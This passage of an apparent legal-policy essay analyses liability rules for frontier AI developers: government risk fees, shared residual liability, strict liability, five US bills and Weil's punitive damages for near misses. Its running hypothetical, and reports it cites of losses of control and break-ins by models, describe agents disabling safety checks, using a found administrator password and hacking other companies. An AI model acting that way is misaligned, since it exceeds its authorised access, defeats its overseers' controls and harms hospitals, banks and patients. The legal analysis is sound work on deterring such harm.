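Trout's other 2024 proposal gives that role to the government. Governments find it hard to refuse disaster victims help or to let an important industry collapse, so they already insure developers for free. Trout would charge every developer above a certain level of computing power a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. He offers this as an alternative to Weil's plan for courts to charge for the risk through punitive damages.

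If experts gave a run a 0.1% chance of leading to a $1 trillion accident, and private insurance would pay the first $20 billion, the fee would be $980 million. A developer that could convince them the chance was only 0.05% would save $490 million.

The difficulty is finding out the risk. Developers know most about it and have the strongest reason to understate it. Trout would survey them along with a much larger number of independent experts, and pay people for their answers by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus based on

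$$\log\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{share that people predicted}}\right)$$

If 30% of respondents say that a disaster is likely, but respondents predicted on average that only 15% would say so, everyone in the 30% earns a bonus. Someone who believes the danger is high will usually expect that view to be more common than others predict. Honest answers therefore earn the most, as long as most other respondents are honest too. To remove the remaining conflict of interest, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

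The method rewards experts for honest estimates, but they can still all make the same mistake. If the true chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the fee should have been $9.8 billion, and the government would be subsidizing the developer by almost $9 billion. If it were 0.01%, the developer would pay ten times too much. Governments now charge nothing, and a rough fee may still be better than that.

A fee must also reward a developer's precautions. Trout criticizes the fees the US government once charged for nuclear cover because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power. An owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. His own fee would depend on computing power, and his sample survey question concerns a model of a given size. Two developers that used the same computing power would then pay much the same, even if only one had trained its agents not to tamper with safety checks.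 To reward precautions, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which outside experts may never have seen.

The plan deals more directly with free riding on safety research. A method that stops agents from switching off safety checks would help every developer, so each would like another to pay for it. Trout would spend some of the fees on matching developers' contributions, by a formula that favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

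$$\left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\dots+\sqrt{c_n}\right)^2$$

If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives the same $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula needs strict policing because a developer could split its money among friendly companies to attract a larger grant.

### Making rivals pay

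*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, Lawfare, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, the other frontier developers, rather than the government, should have to pay the remaining damages. Each developer's share would depend on its own riskiness, which the government would estimate from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. When an insurer fails, state guaranty associations similarly collect money from the surviving insurers to pay the failed insurer's customers' claims.

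After the $100 billion accident, the developer would pay its $20 billion and its rivals would owe the remaining $80 billion. If there were four rivals, the formula might assign them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the risk, so the largest would owe $32 billion and the smallest $8 billion.

The developer's own incentives would hardly change, because its loss would still be capped at $20 billion. Any extra safety has to come from the rivals. In the earlier example, the developer would not pay $150 million a year for a testing programme that saved it $100 million. The programme would also save the four rivals $400 million a year in expected payments. The largest rival would save $160 million, so it could cover the $50 million shortfall alone and still be $110 million better off.

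The case for limiting how many machines the agent can update at once is even stronger. The limit costs $150 million a year and saves the developer nothing, but it would halve the harm, saving the rivals $500 million a year. The largest rival would save $200 million, so it could pay for the limit by itself. Five companies with good lawyers might manage to organize such a deal, which the thousand hospitals and businesses in the earlier example could never have done.

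Each rival would still prefer another to pay, and all of them would need to see how the developer trains and tests its agents, which the developer has good reason to keep from its competitors. An outside auditor could inspect all five companies and report only on safety. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption so that the companies could agree on safety rules. Regulators would have to watch that exemption closely, because rivals could also use a safety agreement to delay a competitor's product or keep out a new competitor.

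Friedman notes that many of the largest US law firms insure one another through mutuals although they compete for clients. That is encouraging, but a law firm's mistakes are common enough for its partners to learn who is careless. An AI developer in a similar mutual would have to persuade a rival to fix something that had never gone wrong.

The formula for dividing the bill has the same weakness as nuclear fees. It uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size, so a large developer could improve its testing without reducing its share. Large developers would also be guaranteeing small ones for free. If a startup with $1 billion released an agent that caused a $100 billion accident, Google and the others would owe the remaining $99 billion. They would have good reason to watch the startup, but it would have no duty to follow their advice unless the law gave them some power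 over it. Foreign developers and people who release free models might contribute nothing, so a statute would have to say whether American companies must pay for their accidents too.

Friedman would normally make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay, to keep it from taking risks at their expense. He also considers having the rivals pay sooner, in case a failing developer is close to an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to someone less careful. Their payments could then be loans to the developer.

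The rivals also have to be able to pay. Nuclear utilities can promise money years in advance because their customers will still need electricity after an accident. A disaster caused by one company's AI agent could frighten customers and investors away from every developer, so a rival might be short of cash just when it owed its $32 billion share. Price-Anderson limits each reactor owner's payment and spreads it over several years, which protects the industry but makes victims wait. If Friedman's rivals owed the full sum immediately, one accident could bankrupt several developers, and the remaining companies would have to cover their unpaid shares.

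## Strict liability for frontier developers

Insurers and industry pools pay only what a developer legally owes, and under negligence law a careful developer owes nothing. Some campaigners and legal scholars want to hold frontier developers strictly liable instead, as US courts already do with companies engaged in "abnormally dangerous" activities.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Blasting is the standard example. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), a company digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite about 125 feet from a garage. The garage's owner did not try to prove that anyone had been careless, and New York's highest court held that he didn't need to. Explosions can damage nearby buildings even when the crew does everything properly, and the court thought the blasting company, rather than its neighbour, should pay for that damage.

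Courts usually take their tests from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of US law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under the Restatement of 1977, a court weighs six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how great the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
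- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger

The 2010 Restatement has only two requirements for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Ramakrishnan points out that common usage now rules out strict liability completely, whereas in 1977 it was one factor among six.

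Training a frontier model fits parts of both tests well. Only a handful of companies do it, and the harm could be enormous. The California attorney general's complaint cites at least 80 losses of control by OpenAI during testing. These suggest that care alone cannot remove the risk.

They could also mean that OpenAI was careless, which would count against strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law already gives companies a reason to take that care. If OpenAI tested its agents without hacking filters, as the nonprofit LASST alleges, a judge might conclude that a careful developer could have tested the same models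 safely.

Selling agents to businesses is harder to call uncommon. The commentary in the 2010 Restatement treats electricity supply as common even if one company provides it, because the wires reach most buildings. Similarly, agents from a few developers could soon reach most offices. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers, including foreign ones, will learn to build models with dangerous abilities. Frontier AI could then stop counting as abnormally dangerous in law simply because so many people were using it.

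Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what their buyers do. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court rejected such a claim against a handgun manufacturer because the danger came from misuse of the gun. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is in a similar position. But a developer often runs the model on its own servers and charges for access, so it takes part in every job the agent does. A hospital's lawyer could argue that this developer is carrying out the dangerous activity as well as selling the product used in it.

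Even if a court accepted that argument, the doctrine covers only physical harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened a mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and she killed her kittens. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the farmer's strict liability claim because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying rocks and vibrations, not for frightening animals. The stroke patient's claim would probably pass this test, since disabling hospitals is one of the main dangers of a careless agent, but the banks' claims would fail because their losses are financial.

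These obstacles bind judges but not legislatures, which can declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous by statute.

### What victims and outsiders would gain

The Future of Life Institute bases much of its case on the difficulty of proving what happened inside a developer's laboratory. Finding an expert to explain the evidence may also be difficult. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organizations, and that these organizations need permission to study the developers' models. Some experts may also still own shares in their former employers.

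Strict liability would spare the patient most of this. She would not have to identify a missing precaution or prove that it would have prevented the accident, so a developer could no longer avoid liability by showing that the precaution it skipped would have removed only 40% of the risk. She would still have to find out whose agent it was, and show that the agent caused the shutdown and that the delay made her lose the use of her arm.

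Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so they may stop looking for it, and the public may learn less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan takes this worry seriously but doubts it matters much, because evidence of bad conduct can raise the damages even when a victim doesn't need it to win. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims, for example, that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of its own safety researchers.

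Strict liability gives a developer a reason to consider how widely to deploy an agent, as well as how carefully. Suppose a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution, and each contractor's use of the agent still exposes outsiders to $20,000 of expected harm a year from the $200 million accident. Under negligence the developer owes nothing and can keep its annual fee at $100,000. Under strict liability it would charge $120,000. A contractor that gains $110,000 a year from the agent would buy it at the lower price but not the higher one. Society is better off if this contractor does not buy it, because the contractor would gain only $10,000 more than it paid while exposing outsiders to $20,000 of expected harm.

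In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil goes further and argues that negligence cannot cover accidents that no known precaution would have prevented, because a court could not identify anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the agent can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the developers have all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

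Ramakrishnan is right about an agent that nobody should have released. But most agents will be worth selling to some customers and not to others, and a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for licensing a good agent to too many contractors. Ramakrishnan himself gives the example of a truck driver who endangers more pedestrians by taking a long route because it is prettier. He says few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for that choice.

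### The case for an improved negligence rule

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm they cause without paying them for all the good they do. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to search its software for weaknesses. The search is worth $2 to the hospital and $8 to patients whose records stay private. Some people who make the same request are hackers, so each search creates $3 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to charge at least $3, and the hospital would refuse. Under negligence, a court could decide that the benefits justified offering the service, so the developer could offer it without expecting to compensate the hackers' victims.

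Weil and Shavell have both answered that the government should subsidize the benefits and still charge for the harm. That works for decisions about whether to build a model. Ramakrishnan points out that it works badly for decisions about what the model will do, because a developer that receives a general grant still loses money on each search. The government would have to pay at least $1 per search and set similar rates for thousands of other tasks, which few legislatures would attempt. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven vaccines off the market, even though they do great good.

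The objection is weaker for the maintenance agent, because the contractor and the data centre receive most of the benefit from finished updates and can pay for it. If they won't pay $120,000 for an agent that costs that much once the risk to outsiders is included, the world probably loses little of value by going without it.

Misuse is a better argument against a broad rule. Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Because people can misuse a general-purpose model in so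 many ways, the risk is also hard to insure, which matters most to small developers that cannot pay a large judgment.

A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line sensibly. An agent that attacks a power grid by itself would count as abnormally dangerous, but an agent that finds flaws in complicated software might help defenders more than attackers. Classifying the second agent means comparing its risks with its benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases.

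When an agent does something egregious that nobody asked for, however, Ramakrishnan and the supporters of strict liability disagree much less. He accepts that carefully drafted strict liability for clear malfunctions would avoid most of these objections, because such a malfunction is strong evidence that the developer was careless. His own malfunction doctrine rests on the same idea. They still disagree about a developer that can prove it was careful, which would owe the patient nothing under Ramakrishnan's rule but would have to pay her under strict liability.

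Ramakrishnan wants to keep that defence mainly because strict liability can deter less than negligence when a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm. In his example, a company's chief lawyer can tell the board under a negligence rule that meeting or exceeding the best testing standards offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer cannot promise that protection, so the decision may fall to managers who worry less about legal risk.

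That is a good reason to be cautious about relying on strict liability for trillion-dollar disasters, but it does little to justify denying the patient compensation after a $200 million accident that the developer could easily pay for.

### Five proposals

Politicians have taken up several versions of these ideas. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted in October 2026 that Congress had not passed a federal AI law.

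The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is for state legislatures, while the other four proposals are federal. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025, according to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act, which the same firm describes in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

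Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act six days later. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

| Proposal | Who is liable | Fault required | Who may sue | Losses covered | Contractual waivers | Insurance required | Status |
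|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | None | Victims; state attorney general | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Void, as are deployers' indemnities | No | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Unclear | Third parties | Harm caused by agents; limits unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Draft, October 2026 |
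| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system | A defect, a failure to warn or a broken warranty | Individuals; state and US attorneys general | Harm to businesses or consumers | Unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | None reported | Introduced September 2025; not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents | Operators: knowledge and recklessness. Developers: no reasonable safeguards although they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | State and US attorneys general, to stop violations; victims in civil suits | Damage or loss from hacking | Unclear | None reported | Announced October 2026; not law |
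| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system | Carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty | People harmed by an AI system | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | None reported | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Only the institute's bill is known to impose strict liability as courts do for blasting. The AI LEAD Act includes a claim called strict liability, but the victim still has to prove a defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, another law firm's account, describes this claim as covering unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) reports that Hawley compared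 the Act to toy law, under which parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. Blackburn's draft appears to use the same approach. Liability under the Hawley–Murphy bill depends on what people knew and what safeguards they used. It is unclear whether Trahan's draft requires fault.

The AI LEAD Act would still help the stroke patient. She would not have to persuade a court that software is a product, and she could use the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include someone who builds a system for their own use, so the Act might also reach an accident during an internal test. The Act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law if the victim sued afterward. Barnes & Thornburg warn that this could lead to a constitutional challenge.

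The institute's bill applies only to catastrophes, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection about useful services. A single wrong diagnosis would not make a developer strictly liable. But the bill adds up deaths caused by all of a developer's models over 12 months. If 200 million people asked a chatbot for medical advice and one in a million died after a wrong answer, the 200 deaths would be twice the threshold. The developer would be liable for them even if the chatbot had saved 2,000 other people.

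The bill also contradicts Ramakrishnan's view of the university that retrains a model badly. If the harm reached the threshold, the developer would be strictly liable and the university would not, although patients could still sue the university for negligence. For five years, a developer that lets anyone download its model would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. That could discourage developers from sharing models that outside safety researchers want to study.

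The institute's bill excludes most small developers because it covers only firms that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. In a 2024 bill, California legislators paired the same threshold with a minimum cost of $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the 10²⁶ threshold will cover smaller and poorer companies unless legislatures raise it.

### The data-centre accident under two of the bills

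If the maintenance agent caused the $200 million accident in a state that had adopted the institute's bill, and the developer was large enough for the bill to apply, the patient's lawyer would have to show that the accident was a catastrophe. Fewer than 100 people died, and lost business is probably not property damage, so the claim would depend on whether shutting down several hospitals and banks significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer would certainly dispute that it did, but the patient seems to have the better argument.

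If the court agreed with her, a developer that had tested the agent carefully would have to pay for her injury, whereas under current law it could owe her nothing. If the developer had been careless, she could win under either rule but would need far less evidence under the bill. She could still sue the contractor for negligence. The contractor's promise to indemnify the developer for this liability would be void. If she had an account with the developer, an arbitration clause or liability cap in its terms would not affect her claim.

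The result for the banks is less certain. The bill covers "all catastrophic harm" but does not specify whether that includes purely financial losses. The banks would argue that the legislature meant to cover precisely this kind of disruption to their business. The developer would answer that the bill draws on the common law of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers only physical harm. A legislature would do well to settle the question before adopting the bill, because most of the $200 million depends on it.

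In the $100 billion version, the developer with $20 billion would bear only a fifth of the expected harm, even under a bill that guaranteed every victim would win. None of the five proposals appears to require insurance that would cover the rest. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act.

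The Hawley–Murphy bill might not apply to the data centre. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley gave almost the same example at a Senate hearing the day before he announced the bill, an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. But his bill extends the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is about hacking, and the contractor had permission to use every machine. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose did not violate the Act's ban on exceeding authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database. A court could decide that the maintenance agent likewise misused its access without hacking anything. The patient would then have to sue for negligence, and the banks would probably get nothing, as under present law.

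If the safety check were on a locked system, and the agent found an administrator's password and used it to get in, the case would look much more like hacking. Under present law, victims would struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make a developer liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and had failed to use reasonable safeguards. A developer that tests its models for hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about those skills. The banks might also recover revenue they lost while the servers were down, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts revenue lost to service interruptions.

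The contractor's liability is harder to predict. MeriTalk describes a rule for operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, which seems to require a court to decide whether software can be reckless. In a newspaper article, Hawley instead described users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That wording would fit the contractor better if the contractor knew the agent might break into locked systems and still left it unattended overnight.

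The bill would also make developers and operators criminally liable, and Murphy says executives could go to prison. As Shavell suggested, that threat could work even when the company cannot pay. Speakers at the event Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. In a civil suit over the stolen password, the developer could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, so the banks would need much the same evidence about training and testing as in a negligence case.

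## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer with $20 billion cannot pay for a $100 billion accident, however strict the liability rule. Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge the developer for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant or deter others.

### When wrongdoers often escape

In the standard economic argument for punitive damages, set out in *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell 1998), courts trying to deter harm should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a developer's agents keep deleting strangers' files, doing $1 million of harm each time, and only one victim in four traces the loss and wins. The developer pays an average of $250,000 per accident. If courts multiply the damages by four, it pays $4 million in one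 case out of four, an average of $1 million per accident. In general, if a share $q$ of wrongs leads to payment, courts should multiply damages by $1/q$.

The multiplier depends only on how often the firm escapes liability. Under current law, punitive damages also depend on how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. Polinsky and Shavell think these factors fit poorly with deterrence.

### Charging for harm that did not happen

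The multiplier cannot help with the $100 billion accident, because a firm that cannot pay $100 billion cannot pay $200 billion either. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes moving the charge to accidents that the firm can afford. Weil would also charge for harm that nobody has suffered, whereas the $1/q$ multiplier covers harm to real victims who never collected.

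In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug and tricks or pressures people into taking part. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

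The same method works for the maintenance agent. If the $100 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the developer does not pay for $800 million of the expected yearly harm. Suppose there is also a 10% yearly chance of a near miss, in which the agent switches off a safety check but an engineer notices before most of the machines go down. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, courts would have to award $8 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, since 10% of $8 billion is $800 million.

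The developer would then have reason to spend $150 million a year on either the testing programme or the limit on simultaneous updates. Under strict liability alone, it would reject both. The table is based on the assumptions that testing halves the chance of both near misses and catastrophes, and that the limit affects only the size of a catastrophe.

| Developer's choice | Expected damages for the catastrophe | Expected punitive damages for near misses | Total per year |
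|---|---|---|---|
| Neither precaution | $200 million | $800 million | $1 billion |
| Testing programme | $100 million | $400 million | $500 million |
| Limit on simultaneous updates | $200 million | $300 million | $500 million |

Either precaution now saves the developer $500 million, the same amount it saves society. The developer gains from the limit only because the jury lowers the award for each near miss from $8 billion to $3 billion when the worst possible accident is smaller. A fixed fine of $8 billion would give the developer no reason to adopt the limit.

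### Weil's formula

A near miss can have many victims, and a developer can have many kinds of near miss. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the charge among them:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

$S$ is the punitive award to one plaintiff, $N$ is the expected harm that the developer could not pay for, $C_P$ is the plaintiff's own loss, and $C_T$ is the total payable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the example, $N$ is $800 million a year. If a near miss does $50 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening each year, $C_T$ is $5 million a year. A patient who lost $2 million, two-fifths of $C_T$, would receive two-fifths of $N$, or $320 million. All the victims together would receive $8 billion.

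The last fraction expresses Weil's most important condition, that precautions that would prevent the small harm must also reduce the large one. $E_P$ is an elasticity that measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. $E_A$ is the average elasticity across all the developer's compensable accidents.

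Suppose half of the agent's payable harm comes from switching off safety checks and half from garbled invoices. Training the agent to respect safety checks would reduce both small and huge shutdowns, so those accidents have an elasticity of 1. Teaching it arithmetic would not help prevent a catastrophe, so the invoices have an elasticity of zero. The average elasticity is 0.5, so victims of the shutdowns would receive twice the usual punitive damages. Victims of the invoices would receive none, so the developer could not reduce its punitive damages by fixing its invoices.

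### The Supreme Court's limits

The ratio of $8 billion in punitive damages to $50 million of harm is 160 to 1. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an award with a ratio of 145 to 1.

Curtis Campbell caused a fatal crash while overtaking on a Utah highway. His insurer, State Farm, turned down offers to settle for the $50,000 his policy covered and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then held him liable for $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the excess, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put for-sale signs on their property. The Campbells sued State Farm, and Utah's courts awarded them $1 million for their distress and $145 million in punitive damages.

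The Supreme Court held that the award violated due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary punishment. It declined to set a fixed limit but wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be valid, and that the limit may be one to one when compensation is substantial. At nine to one, the near miss at the data centre could lead to $450 million in punitive damages, and the developer would expect to pay $45 million a year for a risk that costs outsiders $800 million. At one to one, it would expect to pay $5 million a year.

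Even the $1/q$ multiplier found little support in this case. Utah's supreme court had relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered. But it left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little economic loss, or when an injury is hard to detect.

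Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO used a worthless deed to claim oil and gas rights that it knew belonged to Alliance. The scheme failed and cost Alliance only $19,000, but the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, partly because success would have cost Alliance far more. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a law firm's account of the case, quotes the Court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The near miss at the data centre is much like that shooting.

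However, TXO acted in bad faith, and the company it nearly harmed was the one suing. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that a jury may consider potential harm to the plaintiff but may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A hospital harmed in the near miss could cite what a full shutdown would have done to its own patients, but it could not easily collect for the thousands of other hospitals that would have suffered most of the $100 billion of harm.

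Weil thinks a statute could solve much of this problem, because due process is partly about fair notice, which a statute would give developers. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, also offers some encouragement, finding that the Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a reason for punitive damages but that states keep some freedom to adopt it. Notice would not satisfy the Court's other requirement, that an award be proportionate to the plaintiff's harm. A legislature might do better to authorize a civil penalty for creating the risk. Such a penalty would also make a large punitive award easier to defend, because courts compare punitive damages with the penalties available for similar conduct.

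### Malice or recklessness

Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes recklessness as roughly "really bad negligence", conduct that even a normally unreasonable person would avoid. A court would apply that standard to the people who trained and released the maintenance agent, and they may have tested it as well as their competitors did.

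Weil would drop the requirement. The developer in the example leaves outsiders with $800 million of unpriced risk a year whether its engineers were reckless, careless or unlucky, so deterrence requires the same charge in each case. This follows if punitive damages are meant to correct prices. Many judges and scholars think they also express society's disapproval, which would make an $8 billion punishment hard to justify for a developer that did nothing wrong.

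Weil does not expect courts to adopt his view, since they have not followed Polinsky and Shavell either. He thinks litigants should still try, but he has more hope for legislation. Such legislation is also unlikely to pass, because statutes that change tort law almost always make it harder to sue. Weil replies that charging firms for risk will look moderate once legislators start considering bans on training powerful models. He was still making this case in February 2026, when he spoke at Harvard College (2026).

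### Can a jury estimate the risk?

The $8 billion award assumes a 1% probability, which nobody can measure. At 0.1%, the right award would be $800 million, and estimates from experts on AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

Weil answers part of this objection well. A regulator deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile also has to estimate the risk, and must do so before the agent has failed. A jury hears experts from both sides after a failure that reveals something about the agent. But it is difficult for the jury to use that evidence without hindsight. $N$ is what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or released the agent. The accident makes the agent look more dangerous than it did then, while withdrawing the agent removes most of the remaining danger.

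Weil suggests estimating $N$ by testing the model. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the agent is capable of taking it, and another would estimate the chance that it would take it if it could. Multiplying the two chances by the harm and adding the results for all the routes gives a minimum, since the testers will have missed some routes. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler rule that raises damages for each listed warning sign present in an accident. Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary but would accept a good one written into a statute.

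Valuing the harm is also a problem because, in almost every state, wrongful death damages do not include the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero. He thinks a court that accepted the rest of his argument would find a way around the rule, but he would rather have legislatures change it.

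He also argues that juries can make large errors as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This holds only if developers can afford the awards. If juries award $40 billion in one near miss out of five and nothing in the others, the average award is $8 billion. A developer that can pay only $20 billion would pay an average of $4 billion, half of what it should. Unpredictable awards may also encourage developers to spend more on lawyers than on safety, which is one reason Trout prefers charging a fee before training.

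*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared states with and without ordinary punitive damages and found that they had no significant effect on accident rates, chemical spills or medical malpractice injuries. This is only weak evidence against Weil's rule, because those awards punished misconduct and were not calculated from the risk of a catastrophe. The comparison would also miss some of the effect, since a company that sells the same product nationwide will design it for the strictest states.

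### Fewer near misses, same catastrophe

A developer facing an $8 billion charge for each near miss will try hard to have fewer. It might train the agent on past incidents, which could leave it well behaved in small offices but just as dangerous in a data centre. Weil accepts that this could happen and says it is why courts should give so much weight to elasticity.

If juries apply the formula accurately, a developer gains very little by partly suppressing near misses. Suppose it halves the chance of a near miss to 5% a year and leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. Punitive damages should then be $16 billion per near miss, so the developer still expects to pay $800 million a year. But if it cuts the chance of a near miss to 1%, the damages should be $80 billion, and the developer can pay only $20 billion. Its expected punitive damages fall to $200 million a year, a saving of $600 million,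 although a catastrophe is no less likely. Changing the elasticity estimate can't correct this, because courts can't award damages for near misses that don't happen.

Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face breach could go unreported even in Europe. Settlements could weaken the penalty too. Weil would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which seems fair because $320 million is more than a stroke patient needs. But victims who could keep only $800 million of an $8 billion award would do better to settle for $1 billion, and the developer would save $7 billion.

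### Catastrophes without warning

Some catastrophes may have few near misses or none. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest amount a firm could pay or insure. With only ten, punitive damages cannot cover the most extreme risks. For the developer with $20 billion, ten near misses per catastrophe are enough to cover the $100 billion accident, but a $1 trillion accident would require 49.

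The rule works if developers expect near misses, even if none happen. Under a perfect version of it, developers would be so careful that courts would rarely award anything. Weil concedes that developers who are confident of avoiding near misses may still take too much risk, and that governments might then need to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs.

Warning incidents have not been rare for agents that hack. Scarcella and Merken (2026), in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their models at other companies. But an agent that skips a containment check in a biology laboratory may cause a disaster without any earlier incident. If the first virus to escape is lethal, courts will have had no earlier lawsuit in which to award punitive damages for that risk.

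### The Hugging Face breach under Weil's rule

Under current law, OpenAI would probably owe no punitive damages for the breach. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and for a company the evidence must implicate an officer, director or managing agent. OpenAI's staff say the company never intended the break-in.

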